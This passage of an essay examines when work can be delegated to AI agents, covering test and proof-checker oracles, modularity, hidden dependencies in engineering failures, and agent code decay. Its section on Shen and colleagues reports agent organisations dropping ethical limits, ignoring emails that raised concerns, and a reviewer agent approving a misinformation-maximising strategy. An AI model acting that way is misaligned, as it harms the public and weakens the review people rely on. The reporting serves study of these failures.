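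This is strong evidence that the oracle mattered, because the kernel was just as coupled after Carlini introduced GCC as before. But the method also depended on the kernel's structure and existing interfaces. Carlini could mix the two compilers' output to find the fault only because a C compiler processes files separately and both compilers followed the same conventions for passing data between functions.

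Coupling also made some faults harder to locate. Carlini had to use another technique to find pairs of files that worked separately but failed together. Suppose each trial gives a random tenth of the files to the new compiler. A file that fails by itself will be included in about one trial in ten, but both files of a pair that fails only together will be included in about one in a hundred.

Some of the work was easy to check but couldn't be delegated successfully, because the agents weren't able to do it. Linux requires the code for one early stage of starting a PC to fit within 32 kilobytes, but the new compiler's version took up more than 60, so the compiler calls GCC for that stage. The programs it produces also run slower than those GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations, but new features and repairs frequently broke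 features that already worked. Newer models might be able to do this work.

The compiler's tests could measure whether it handled C correctly, but there was no good test for other qualities, such as whether people would be able to maintain it in five years. Carlini judged the code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert Rust programmer might write. Chris Lattner, who has created several programming languages and compilers, also reviewed it. Willison (2026) summarises Lattner's view: AI automates software implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important.

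### Two machine-checked proofs

Two cases in mathematics used the same oracle, Lean, but had very different starting points. Lean is a programming language and proof checker in which people or AI models write definitions, statements and proofs.

The first case is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that gives a complete list of these groups. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite ones. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof in Lean. The work took 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines.

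*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, includes the blueprint the agents started from, which divides the proof into 108 milestones and draws on 139 papers and books. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news article, the project also divided the work into about 380 smaller tasks. Mathematics is well suited to being divided this way because the statement of a theorem is an interface. Someone who uses the theorem needs to know its exact statement, but not its proof.

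People's division of the work was not perfectly clean. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes a separate project that formalised four theorems from the same classification. The original papers used inconsistent notation and definitions and left some conditions unstated, and the project had to reconcile two classic works whose definitions conflicted. The project's network had 30,298 mathematical statements and 186,187 dependencies, about six per statement, and its longest chain was 458 levels deep.

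That project also ran independent tasks in parallel, proved shared prerequisites once, and made changes that could affect the whole proof one at a time. 韩 reports that this was 4.2 times as fast as working without parallel tasks. This is evidence that dividing the work saves time, but it doesn't show that the proof would have been impossible otherwise.

Axiom's checking found 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. 虎嗅网 reports that a key step in a 1986 proof was false, with the group PSL₂(49) as a counterexample. The agents and two experts on the classification closed the gap by proving a new theorem. The repair was fairly contained because it reached the same result by a different route. If the Unbalanced Group Theorem itself had been false, every argument that relied on it would have been in doubt.

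The formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem also started from an existing human proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude finished it in 11 days and proved 30,300 smaller theorems along the way. Mathematicians had already written an 86-page blueprint, but it covered only the first phase of the work.

The invariant subspace problem had no known proof to divide into parts. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space, and a subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a standard kind of space in mathematics, has an invariant closed subspace other than zero and the whole space. In December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page proof by Claude that the answer is no. The proof constructs an operator with no such subspace.

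According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), from the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal Claude model found the proof on November 14, nine days after reading a construction from an OpenAI result on a related but more modest problem. That construction gave Claude a starting point, but it still had to find a single construction that rules out every possible subspace, and no existing plan set out the steps.

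Lean accepted this proof too, so a proof checker can check work that nobody divided beforehand. But that doesn't show that the classification could have been done without dividing the work. The invariant subspace proof has 3,753 lines of Lean, less than a ten-thousandth as many as the classification, and an agent can keep its five-page argument in its context window. The tasks also differ, because the agents translated a known argument for the classification, while the model had to discover the invariant subspace proof.

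### Checking the statement as well as the proof

When Lean accepts a proof, a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. Matemáticas y sus fronteras points out that no machine checked this for the invariant subspace problem. Anthropic's files list small differences between the paper and the Lean version, including an extra factor of two in one estimate.

*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how outside auditors rebuilt the proof, ran it through three separate checkers, and unpacked the formal statement to confirm that it concerned Hilbert spaces. The type of space mattered because mathematicians had already found counterexamples in the more general Banach spaces in the 1980s. The auditors also removed a single condition, that the subspace be closed, which makes the claim false,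 and the proof then failed as it should have.

Checking only the statement and the definitions it uses is much easier than reading a long proof. It's harder for the classification, whose statement has to correctly describe 18 infinite families and 26 individual groups. But in both cases, a person who trusts the checker can ignore how the steps of the proof depend on each other. For verification, this is the best argument that a strong oracle can replace modularity.

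A proof checker can also confirm a theorem without confirming the written proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines how AI models translate written mathematics into Lean. It concludes that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof. If the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, the Lean proof still establishes it. But someone who had delegated checking the written proof would still not know whether that proof is correct.

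### Security proofs for 123 libraries

Proof checkers can also verify ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use) in a project with the company Theorem. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for testing open-source software.

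Each library therefore already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed it large numbers of varied inputs to try to crash it. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the project automatically turned these tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash. In the process, it found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including one in libexpat that let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

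The proof for a compiled program with 18,000 machine instructions was about 600,000 lines long, or 33 lines per instruction. No person could reasonably review that, but nobody who trusts the checker and the specification needs to.

The proofs cover only single-threaded test programs compiled for RISC-V, one type of processor, and the parts of a library that those programs use. Larger inputs could still cause a crash, and a library that never crashes can still return wrong answers. OpenNET reports a more ambitious proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a method for compressing data, follows a published standard. That proof was possible because the standard already described what the code should do.

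Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and modelling the program accurately. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound. In one case they discuss, an Anthropic engineer asked Claude to describe some of the company's software in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes, but this didn't establish that the software was correct. If an agent writes both the program and the specification, it may make the same mistake in each.

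### Separating the two explanations

The table gives an example of each combination of structure and oracle.

| | Strong oracle | Weak oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Modular work | Proving that a library's test program can't crash | Designing a logo |
| Coupled work | Translating Bun into Rust | Reorganising the C compiler so that people can maintain it |

Both explanations predict that the library proofs would go well and that reorganising the compiler would be difficult, so neither example helps us choose between them. Bun's code was tightly coupled but its tests were strong, so its success favours the oracle explanation, although the old code made the translation easier to divide.

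Logo design also helps separate the effect of modularity from that of easy checking, because the job is modular but the result is hard to check. The Remote Labor Index provides weaker evidence on this question because many of its projects, though self-contained, had tightly coupled parts.

These examples are also a biased sample. Companies are more likely to publish a rewrite that worked than one they abandoned, and several of these reports come from the company that makes the model. Controlled comparisons would be more informative.

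One way to separate the effect of coupling from that of the oracle is to keep the work the same and change the oracle. Carlini did this informally when he introduced GCC as an oracle. Lyu and colleagues' instruction to check everything also helped some agents, but only where the agents had a reference program. Another way is to keep the oracle equally good and change the coupling. Mohammadi and colleagues' small trials of independent fixes and a coupled migration come closest to this, although the two jobs differed in other ways.

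A better experiment would vary both the program's structure and the tests available to agents. Researchers could give agents modular and tightly coupled versions of the same program, let some agents use a complete test suite and others only a tenth of it, and judge every result with further tests that no agent had seen. With the complete suite, the gap in results between the two versions should disappear if only the tests matter, but remain if structure matters separately.

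The formula for repeated attempts suggests that a stricter test can greatly reduce the risk that coupling creates for the person who accepts the result. Suppose coupling reduces the chance that an attempt is correct from 10% to 1%. If the test passes one bad attempt in 100, the share of accepted results that are wrong rises from 8% to 50%. If it passes only one in 10,000, the share rises from 0.1% to 1%. Even with the stricter test, coupling would still make the agent need about ten times as many attempts.

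## When do well-defined modules hide faults?

Well-defined modules can hide faults when people check each one only against its own interface and specification. If these leave something out, every module can pass while the whole fails. Testing the whole result can catch faults in how the modules fit together, but people often divide work into modules so that they don't have to test everything at once. A clean division can even make the fault harder to find, because nobody has a reason to check how the modules interact.

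### How sound parts make a faulty whole

Two modules may rest on assumptions that don't match. Suppose a theatre's booking module must confirm a seat within 30 seconds, and its payment module must cancel any charge that is still unconfirmed after 20. Both meet their specifications, and they work well together until a busy day, when some confirmations take more than 20 seconds and those customers get seats without paying for them.

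People can also read the same specification differently. Colfer and Baldwin describe a case in which Chrysler gave a supplier explicit interface specifications for the Jeep Cherokee's windscreen wipers. The supplier misunderstood some of them, the design failed, and the two firms had to start again. On the second attempt, their engineers met in person and phoned each other every day.

Modules that never exchange data can still have a hidden dependency. If two programs each use up to 60% of a server's memory, both will pass their own tests but can crash the server when they run together.

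Some requirements apply to the whole system, and designers can divide a few of these into a budget for each module. If a web page must load within two seconds and each request passes through five modules in turn, a limit of 0.4 seconds per module is enough. Security and privacy are harder to divide this way. Suppose a shop prints the last four digits of a customer's card on receipts, and the customer's bank accepts those digits as proof of identity over the phone. Each practice might pass a review by itself, but a thief who finds a receipt can get into the account. A hospital might remove patients' names from a research file but leave their postcodes and dates of birth. Anyone with a club's membership list that includes the same details could work out many of the names.

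### Dividing the work too early

Colfer and Baldwin reviewed studies of how common mirroring is and also studies of how well organisations performed. The table shows the performance results for firms. "Partly mirrored" firms knew about more of the system than their own tasks required.

| Ties between people and technical dependencies | Performed well | Performed poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | 21 | 6 |
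| Partly mirrored | 20 | 0 |
| Not mirrored | 13 | 10 |

Colfer and Baldwin give the total as 64, but this seems to leave out the six mirrored cases that performed poorly. The rows add up to 70, which matches their count of 74 performance studies minus the four on open projects.

They attribute all ten failures of unmirrored firms to premature modularisation. These firms reorganised around a supposedly modular product before they understood its latent dependencies. They dealt with unexpected interactions as they came up, and performance suffered. This explanation is plausible, but it depends partly on hindsight. A firm that divided its work just as early but never happened to run into a hidden dependency would probably count as a success for mirroring.

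The table shows 20 successes and no failures for partial mirroring. This would be very strong evidence in a random sample, but Colfer and Baldwin suspect that it reflects how researchers choose cases, since management scholars often study successful firms to learn from them. Other firms may have tried partial mirroring and failed without anyone writing about it. Partial mirroring also costs more to sustain, because a firm has to pay for knowledge of work it doesn't do.

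Firms can succeed at modular design if they first learn how the parts interact. Colfer and Baldwin give the example of Black & Decker, which developed a range of power tools with standard components after an intense effort involving several departments.

### Ford and Hyundai

Two carmakers that adopted modules at about the same time got very different results. MacDuffie (2013), in *Modularity-as-Property, Modularization-as-Process, and 'Modularity'-as-Frame*, compares them using interviews with their engineers and managers. Both used the car industry's usual definition of a module, which is a group of neighboring parts that a factory can install in one step. Such modules are convenient for assembly, but functions such as the electrical system run through several of them.

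A task force at Ford divided the whole vehicle into 19 modules. Senior executives had the computer industry in mind and hoped suppliers would design modules by themselves. Visteon, a supplier that Ford had recently spun off, designed an instrument panel that it expected to weigh 44% less and cost 20% less than a traditional one.

The panel passed its initial tests but failed every test under extreme conditions. Its ribbon wiring, for example, didn't meet Ford's requirements for temperature and vibration. The top was also supposed to open on a hinge so that mechanics could replace the circuit boards, but a Ford engineer doubted it could open with the windscreen in place. A check of the panel alone could easily have missed this problem, because the windscreen belonged to another part of the car.

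The team had planned to use all 19 modules in its new model but used none. Hidden dependencies were only part of the reason. One assembly plant had no room to install the front end in one step, and Ford couldn't find a supplier that could design and build the whole inner door. Ford's tests also caught the panel's faults before any customer bought an affected car. So the case is better evidence that early modularisation wastes effort than that it lets faults through.

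A more serious fault did reach Ford's customers at about this time. MacDuffie notes that investigators of the many Ford Explorer rollover accidents identified the most likely cause as an interaction between the design of the vehicle, which Ford made, and the design of its tyres, which Firestone made.

Hyundai buys its modules from Mobis, which used to be a division of the same conglomerate. A Mobis manager told MacDuffie that 30% to 40% of its engineers had come from Hyundai and the rest from component makers, so together they understood both the car and its parts. Noise and vibration depend on many parts of a car, so the chassis engineers can't fix them alone. When these problems arise, engineers from both companies meet frequently until they resolve them.

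This is partial mirroring, and MacDuffie credits it with steady improvements in design. But the comparison covers only two companies, and he doesn't report how many faults either one missed. Mobis's commercial success is weak evidence about its engineering, because it also paid lower wages than Hyundai and earned high margins on spare parts.

### The grounded aircraft

In May 1997, Cathay Pacific and Dragonair grounded their 15 Airbus A330s. Flight International reported that the aircraft had suffered five in-flight engine shutdowns since the previous November, four of them because of bearing failures. The bearing was in a gearbox that Hispano-Suiza made for Rolls-Royce's Trent 700 engine. According to a later report in Flight International, oil had to cross a 20-millimetre gap to reach the bearing, and too little arrived. Rolls-Royce closed the gap with a design it already used on a larger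 engine, reducing the operating temperature from 170°C to 120°C.

Prencipe (2004), in *Change, Coordination, and Capabilities*, explains why engine makers were poorly prepared for faults like this. Gearbox technology had been stable for 20 years, and the interface between gearbox and engine was well understood, so engine makers left the gearbox design to specialist suppliers, and some cut back their own involvement. Then they launched much more powerful engines, and the change in scale caused problems that neither they nor their suppliers could manage. Two of the three largest engine makers had trouble with their gearboxes. The technical director of one told Prencipe that "we have lost the ability to integrate them".

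That company had bought its gearboxes through an ordinary contract. The other company in trouble had partnered with its supplier, and their development teams worked in the same place, so better communication alone wasn't enough. Prencipe concludes that an engine maker also has to know enough about gearboxes to benefit from working with a supplier. The third company used a supplier from its own group and kept investing in gearbox technology, and its engine performed well.

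With only three companies, differences in the engines could explain the result. Flight International's reports also describe a weakness inside the gearbox, so a tougher test of the gearbox alone might have revealed it. The strongest evidence for Prencipe's explanation is that the interface had worked for years but became inadequate when the engine changed. Colfer and Baldwin mention two fleets grounded because of design flaws, probably these two.

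### Perrow on accidents that nobody expected

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents of this general kind are inevitable in some systems. He gives the example of a person who misses a job interview. She has locked herself out and has lent her spare key to a friend. Her neighbour's car won't start, a strike has stopped the buses, and all the taxis are taken. Each failure is trivial and has a backup, but taxis are a poor backup for buses during a bus strike because everyone else needs one too.

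According to Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book, he distinguished system accidents from component failures by whether the designers had anticipated how the failures would interact. He thought a system was prone to system accidents if it had both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in unfamiliar, unplanned or invisible ways. Tight coupling means that there is no slack or buffer, so trouble spreads from one part to another before anyone can intervene.

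Perrow's sense of coupling differs from the sense in which coupling is the degree to which a change in one part may force changes in others. A tangled program can have plenty of slack in Perrow's sense while developers are still working on it, since they can run tests and undo a bad change. Suppose instead that one agent forecasts a shop's sales and another orders stock as soon as each forecast arrives. The two are easy to change separately because only one number passes between them, but they are tightly coupled in Perrow's sense because a wrong forecast becomes a wrong order before anyone has seen it. His kind of coupling therefore affects whether anyone can check the work in time.

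The usual remedy for unreliable parts is to add backups. Perrow thought this could make matters worse, because every backup adds new ways for parts to interact (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2018).

One objection is that the theory may be impossible to disprove. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that a long record without a system accident doesn't rule out one in the future. It is also hard to decide what counts as a part. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, which applies the theory to an aviation case, observes that an interface can itself be considered a part of the system. The A330 gearbox, for example, was a single failed component to an airline, but an engineer who opened it would see two components, the oil jet and the bearing, that didn't work together.

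Researchers who study high-reliability organisations object that some organisations run dangerous technology for decades with very few accidents, by training constantly and paying careful attention to small errors. Perrow acknowledged that better organisation and technology had reduced both complexity and tight coupling in air traffic control. His theory is much more useful as a warning about where to expect surprises than as a way to predict how often they will happen.

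### Leveson on safety as a property of the whole

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, agrees with Perrow about the difficulty but thinks he is too pessimistic about overcoming it. She argues that safety is a property of a whole system and that engineers often confuse it with the reliability of the parts. A valve may open every time it receives the signal, but nobody can tell whether opening it is safe without knowing about the rest of the plant.

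One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, the movement probably made their sensors send a false touchdown signal. The software then shut down the engines while the craft was still well above the ground. In Leveson's analysis, the legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had not considered how the legs' movement would affect the software.

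Her remedy is to start with the accidents that must not happen, work out what would prevent them, and derive each part's requirements from that. Its weakness is that somebody has to think of the accidents first.

Checks of the parts can establish something about the whole when somebody has made an argument that connects the parts to the requirement, as with the two modules that keep an account's balance from becoming negative. The Mars lander's designers had no such argument for their touchdown signal.

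### Do agents' instruction files match the code?

Coding agents start each session without any memory of a project, so developers write instruction files describing how the code is organised. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) tested whether 3,602 of these files, from 3,346 open-source projects, were accurate.

The researchers checked two kinds of statement. Path claims give the agent a location, such as the folder that holds the database code. Dependency rules specify which parts of the program may use which others. A language model helped extract the statements and people reviewed its work. The researchers then compared the statements with the code and its history.

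The path claims were mostly right. About 5% of the 41,090 claims pointed to something the researchers couldn't find, but they estimate that 2.2% were real errors, compared with 3.5% in the projects' ordinary introductory files. When moving code made a claim out of date, developers corrected the claim 61% of the time, usually in the same change.

The dependency rules were much less reliable. The code already broke 33 of the 184 rules (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of these stayed broken. Older code usually caused the violations. Ghimire and Damian conclude that the rules often describe the architecture a team wants instead of the one it has.

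A rule like this can still be a good instruction. A team replacing an old library has good reason to tell agents not to use it in new code. But the same rule is dangerous when read as a description of the existing code. If a file forbids the payment code from using the customer database, a checker might conclude that a change to the database can't affect payments. Agents are likely to make this mistake too, since Mohammadi and colleagues found that agents follow a written standard even when working code contradicts it.

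The 18% is a rough figure because only 184 rules in more than 3,000 projects were testable. The test also covered only import statements, in which one file names another that it uses, so it would have missed most latent dependencies.

The researchers also looked at whether agents break the rules more often than people do. In 7,480 changes, those with visible signs of help from an agent broke a rule 0.29% of the time, compared with 0.16% for the rest. With only 14 new violations in total, this difference could easily be chance.

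### When nobody's task includes the ethics

Ethical limits also apply to the whole job. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents still respect such limits when several of them share the work. Most of their experiments used Claude models, and they counted a model as aligned if it followed the principles its developer, Anthropic, had published for it.

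They compared a single agent with an organisation of agents running the same model on 12 tasks. In ten, a simulated consultancy wrote a business proposal for a client. Each of these tasks was based on a real case in which a US agency took action against a company, such as a bank that increased its profits through discriminatory lending. In the other two, a software team built a system, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The news system could get more views by recommending misinformation, and the hospital system could save money by missing sepsis cases.

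With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. The table shows the average differences on a scale from 0 to 1, and how they changed with the newer Opus 4.5.

| Setting | Business advantage of organisation, Opus 4.1 | Ethics disadvantage, Opus 4.1 | Business advantage, Opus 4.5 | Ethics disadvantage, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
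| News recommendations | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A language model graded the consultancy's proposals, so the researchers also had people rate 74 of them without knowing which came from an organisation. Their average ethics rating was 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for organisations. Single agents also refused more often to write a proposal, and each refusal was scored as perfectly ethical, but this explained only about 22% of the gap.

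The transcripts suggest how the organisations came to neglect ethics. A manager agent divided the job, and any limit it didn't write into a subtask tended to disappear. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those assigned to financial projections or web searches did their work without considering them. Some agents ignored emails that raised concerns, then stopped writing to the senders. An agent working alone saw the whole problem and always considered the ethics explicitly.

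Adding reviewers didn't solve the problem. In one run, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm itself, but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. Shen and colleagues also tried simple review-based interventions, but these did not close the gap. They suggest that having a reviewer may make agents less careful, since each can assume that ethics is somebody else's job. Perrow gave a similar warning about backups.

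The results vary a lot by model. With Opus 4.5, the gap almost closed in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed the same for news recommendations. The researchers found a similarly large gap with Claude Sonnet 4 but no consistent gap with two GPT models. One GPT model scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and the other had trouble sending emails in the right format. The researchers designed the tasks to set business goals against ethics, so the size of the gap doesn't show how often it would appear in ordinary work. The study does show that each agent can complete its own task while the organisation breaks a limit that the same model would respect when working alone.

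### What a checker needs beyond the interface

A checker who has only the interfaces can confirm that each part meets them, but can't tell what the interfaces leave out. Somebody therefore has to understand how the whole system works and what it is for. Brusoni and Prencipe (2001) call firms with this role systems integrators, and argue that these firms need to know about more technologies than they use in their own work. An agent might be able to fill this role if the system fits in its context window. Whoever fills it also needs the authority to stop the work. In Shen and colleagues' organisations, some agents noticed ethical problems, but the others carried on without them.

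The whole system also needs tests with inputs that the builders didn't choose. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, agents usually tested a program after breaking it but never tried an input that would reveal the fault. Visteon's panel passed its tests until Ford tried it under extreme conditions. Testers can rarely try everything, but they can choose combinations efficiently. A program with ten on-off settings has 1,024 configurations, but six well-chosen tests can cover every combination of any two settings. Those tests would expose any fault that always appears with a particular combination of two settings, though they could miss one that requires three.

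Finally, the checker has to look for unrecorded dependencies. The checker can find some by comparing the written rules with the code, as Ghimire and Damian did, and others by reading maintenance records. Another method is to change one module, for example by making it slower or having it return an unusual but permitted value, and see what else stops working. Asking who is responsible for each interface might have exposed the one that no agent owned in the Lua interpreter. These searches can't prove that no hidden dependencies remain, and a change of scale like the one in the aircraft engines can create new ones later.

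## Does existing structure still matter if agents can restructure the work?

Most of the evidence so far is about agents working within a job's existing structure, but agents can also change that structure. In the Bun rewrite, for instance, they moved code between files to break up circular dependencies. If restructuring becomes easy, how people divided a job beforehand may no longer predict whether they can delegate it.

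### Cause, sign or passing constraint

Modularity may help agents because an agent working on one part needs to know less about the rest. Or it may only be a sign of a careful team, which would also have written the documentation and tests that help agents. It could also matter only until agents can take in a whole job at once.

The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to reorganise. If modularity makes work easier to delegate, untangling a program will help. If it is only a sign that work is easy to delegate, it can still help a manager choose which jobs to hand over, but untangling the program would do little good. And if agents need modularity only for now, a company could spend a year untangling its code and finish just as the benefit disappears.

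| What may really help | Comparison that would isolate it | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Few dependencies between parts | Modular and tangled versions of one program, with the same documents and tests | Trivedi and Schmitt varied tidiness and found no difference in success |
| Documentation | The same code with correct, missing and outdated documents | Mohammadi and colleagues found that correct documents helped and outdated ones did harm |
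| Tests | The same code with all of its tests or only a few | Carlini's agents got past the Linux kernel after he added GCC as an oracle |
| Familiarity | The same program with its real names and with invented ones | Mohammadi and colleagues' models, working from memory, passed fewer tests after renaming |
| Digital records | The same job before and after somebody writes down what the staff know | None |
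| Limits of current agents | The first comparison, repeated with each new model | Lyu and colleagues' newer agents divided their own code more |

None of the agent studies described so far makes the first comparison in full. The comparison is also harder to make than it looks, because splitting a program means writing interfaces, which are a kind of documentation. We can't learn much about digital records from software, because nearly everything a coding agent needs is already in a file.

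### The redesign of Mozilla

People were restructuring software long before agents could. In 1998, Netscape released its web browser's code as an open-source project called Mozilla. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2006) compared Mozilla with Linux and then tracked a deliberate redesign of the browser. Mozilla was at first much less modular than Linux. The redesign cut its propagation cost, the average share of files that one change could affect, from more than 17% to less than 3%, which was lower than that of the Linux version compared.

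Mozilla was a web browser before and after it was restructured, so its original tangled structure wasn't necessary for a browser. A forecast of what people could delegate, based on the structure in early 1998, would have been out of date within a year.

But the new structure didn't last. Mozilla's code became the basis of Firefox, and *How maintainable is the Firefox codebase?* (Almossawi, 2013) measured 23 Firefox releases. Propagation cost rose from 4% in version 1.0 to 24% in version 5.0, then levelled off. Almossawi used different tools and a different selection of files from the 2006 study, so only the trend is comparable. Over the same releases, the code inside the files became slightly simpler on average, so a project's files can get simpler even while the effects of a change spread further.

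### What agents do to their own code

If agents can restructure work whenever they need to, they should be able to keep their own programs well organized. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. The agent writes a program at the first checkpoint. At each later one, it gets new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. The requirements describe only what the program must do, so the agent chooses the structure. It never sees the tests.

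One problem starts with a tool for searching Python code. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic fixes, and three more languages. An agent that scatters assumptions about Python through its first version will have to undo them at the second checkpoint.

Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. To calculate it, they give each function a weight:

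weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total weight that is in functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, which weighs 200, and five functions that each have 4 paths and 25 lines and weigh 20. Its erosion is 200 ÷ 300, or 0.67.

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models and compared their programs with 473 open-source Python projects.

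| | Agents | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |

In one run, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, partly because the model wrote nearly identical code for each of seven options. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 14.8% of the checkpoints, and no model solved a whole problem. The scoring is strict, because one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail.

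The growth rates are only roughly comparable. Each step for the agents is a new set of requirements, but a step for the projects is the gap between two sampled changes, which may have been small. The projects are also mature libraries, while the agents were working on small tools they had just started.

Agents told to avoid bad habits started with cleaner code, but in most cases the code still got worse as they worked. With GPT-5.5, such an instruction reduced average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints solved fell to 9.2%. Feedback during the work may work better. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports that agents reworked most of the functions listed in a complexity report, which lowered erosion without any detectable effect on correctness.

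Newer models write less redundant code, so that weakness may turn out to be temporary, but complexity still builds up in a few functions. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a results page from a company that helped fund the benchmark, lists GPT-6 Astra with a verbosity of 0.16, slightly below the open-source average. The model's erosion was 0.56 at the highest effort setting and 0.70 at medium effort, both far above the open-source average.

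Agents' effect on real projects is harder to determine. Orlanski and colleagues compared 321 of the open-source projects before and after January 2024, by which time AI assistance was becoming common. Erosion was higher afterwards in 59% of them, but the typical increase was only 0.014. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) cites several large studies that report more duplication and rewriting of code as AI assistants spread. One is from GitClear, which sells code analysis, so its findings need independent confirmation. Even the independent studies don't show that AI caused the increases that coincided with its arrival.

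### Does the decay make later work harder?

Neither of these measures captures coupling. In a program made of short, simple functions, every function can still depend on the others. Erosion was also a poor predictor of how agents did at the next checkpoint. Its correlation was −0.02 with the share of tests passed and 0.17 with cost. Program length predicted both better, with correlations of −0.21 and 0.50.

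Two experiments test more directly whether agents' code is harder to build on. In one, Patel and colleagues removed the contents of certain functions from real projects and had an agent write them again, keeping only versions that passed the existing tests. An agent then attempted the same follow-on task twice, once starting from the agent's code and once from the original human code. It did worse with the agent's code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13 percentage points.

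Standard measures of complexity didn't explain the difference between the human and agent versions. A better clue was whether the agent had changed how the program checked its inputs or handled errors. When only one version led to success, the odds that it was the human one were 1.83 times as high if the agent had made such a change. The agent's version of a function might, for example, return an empty value where the original stopped with an error. The function's name and inputs are the same and the tests still pass, but later code may rely on the error, a latent dependency that measures of tidiness would miss.

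*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 sequences of three real changes to Python projects. Agents made the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from their own. Their success rate on the new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work, and the gap grew to 14 points when all the tests for earlier changes also had to pass.

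Nearly all of this disadvantage came from faults already in the agent's code. In 68% of cases, the agent's own starting code failed at least one earlier test, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with every test passing. When the starting code passed the earlier tests and didn't already solve the new task, agents ended up passing every test 57.0% of the time from their own code and 54.3% from the developers'. Pan and colleagues also checked whether agents failed more often after changes that affected many other parts of the program, which is close to a measure of coupling. They found no detectable link, but had only 36 such failures to analyse.

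The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For starting code that passed the earlier tests, Pan and colleagues' estimate for the new task alone ranges from 4 points worse to 1 point better. Patel and colleagues found an average gap of 4 points on bug fixes. In both studies, hidden differences in behaviour did more harm than untidy structure. This suggests that tidiness is mostly a sign of good work and does little by itself to help agents succeed. The results are much less informative about coupling in large systems, because Pan and colleagues' median project had about 1,700 lines and an agent could read all of it before changing anything.

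### The designers' disagreement

Software designers are divided on the same question. In *Software Design in the Agentic Age*, Mathias Verraes (2026) describes a retreat in Switzerland where about 60 people from the industry debated it. One camp held that low coupling, clear names and similar qualities exist to help human readers and to make changes easier, and that agents don't need them because they can make changes easily anyway.

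The other camp replied that models learned from human language and benefit from clarity as people do. Tangled code fills an agent's context window and costs more to process. Agents also imitate the code around them, so bad code leads to more bad code. A case from Pan and colleagues fits this last argument. An agent made a faulty change to a program that reads lists of edits, then failed the next task because it reused the faulty logic. It succeeded when it started from the developers' code instead.

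Verraes thinks quality is the safer bet because a team can stop investing in it if it turns out not to matter, whereas a team that neglected it faces expensive repairs if it does. He also wants people to be able to take the work back if AI becomes too costly.

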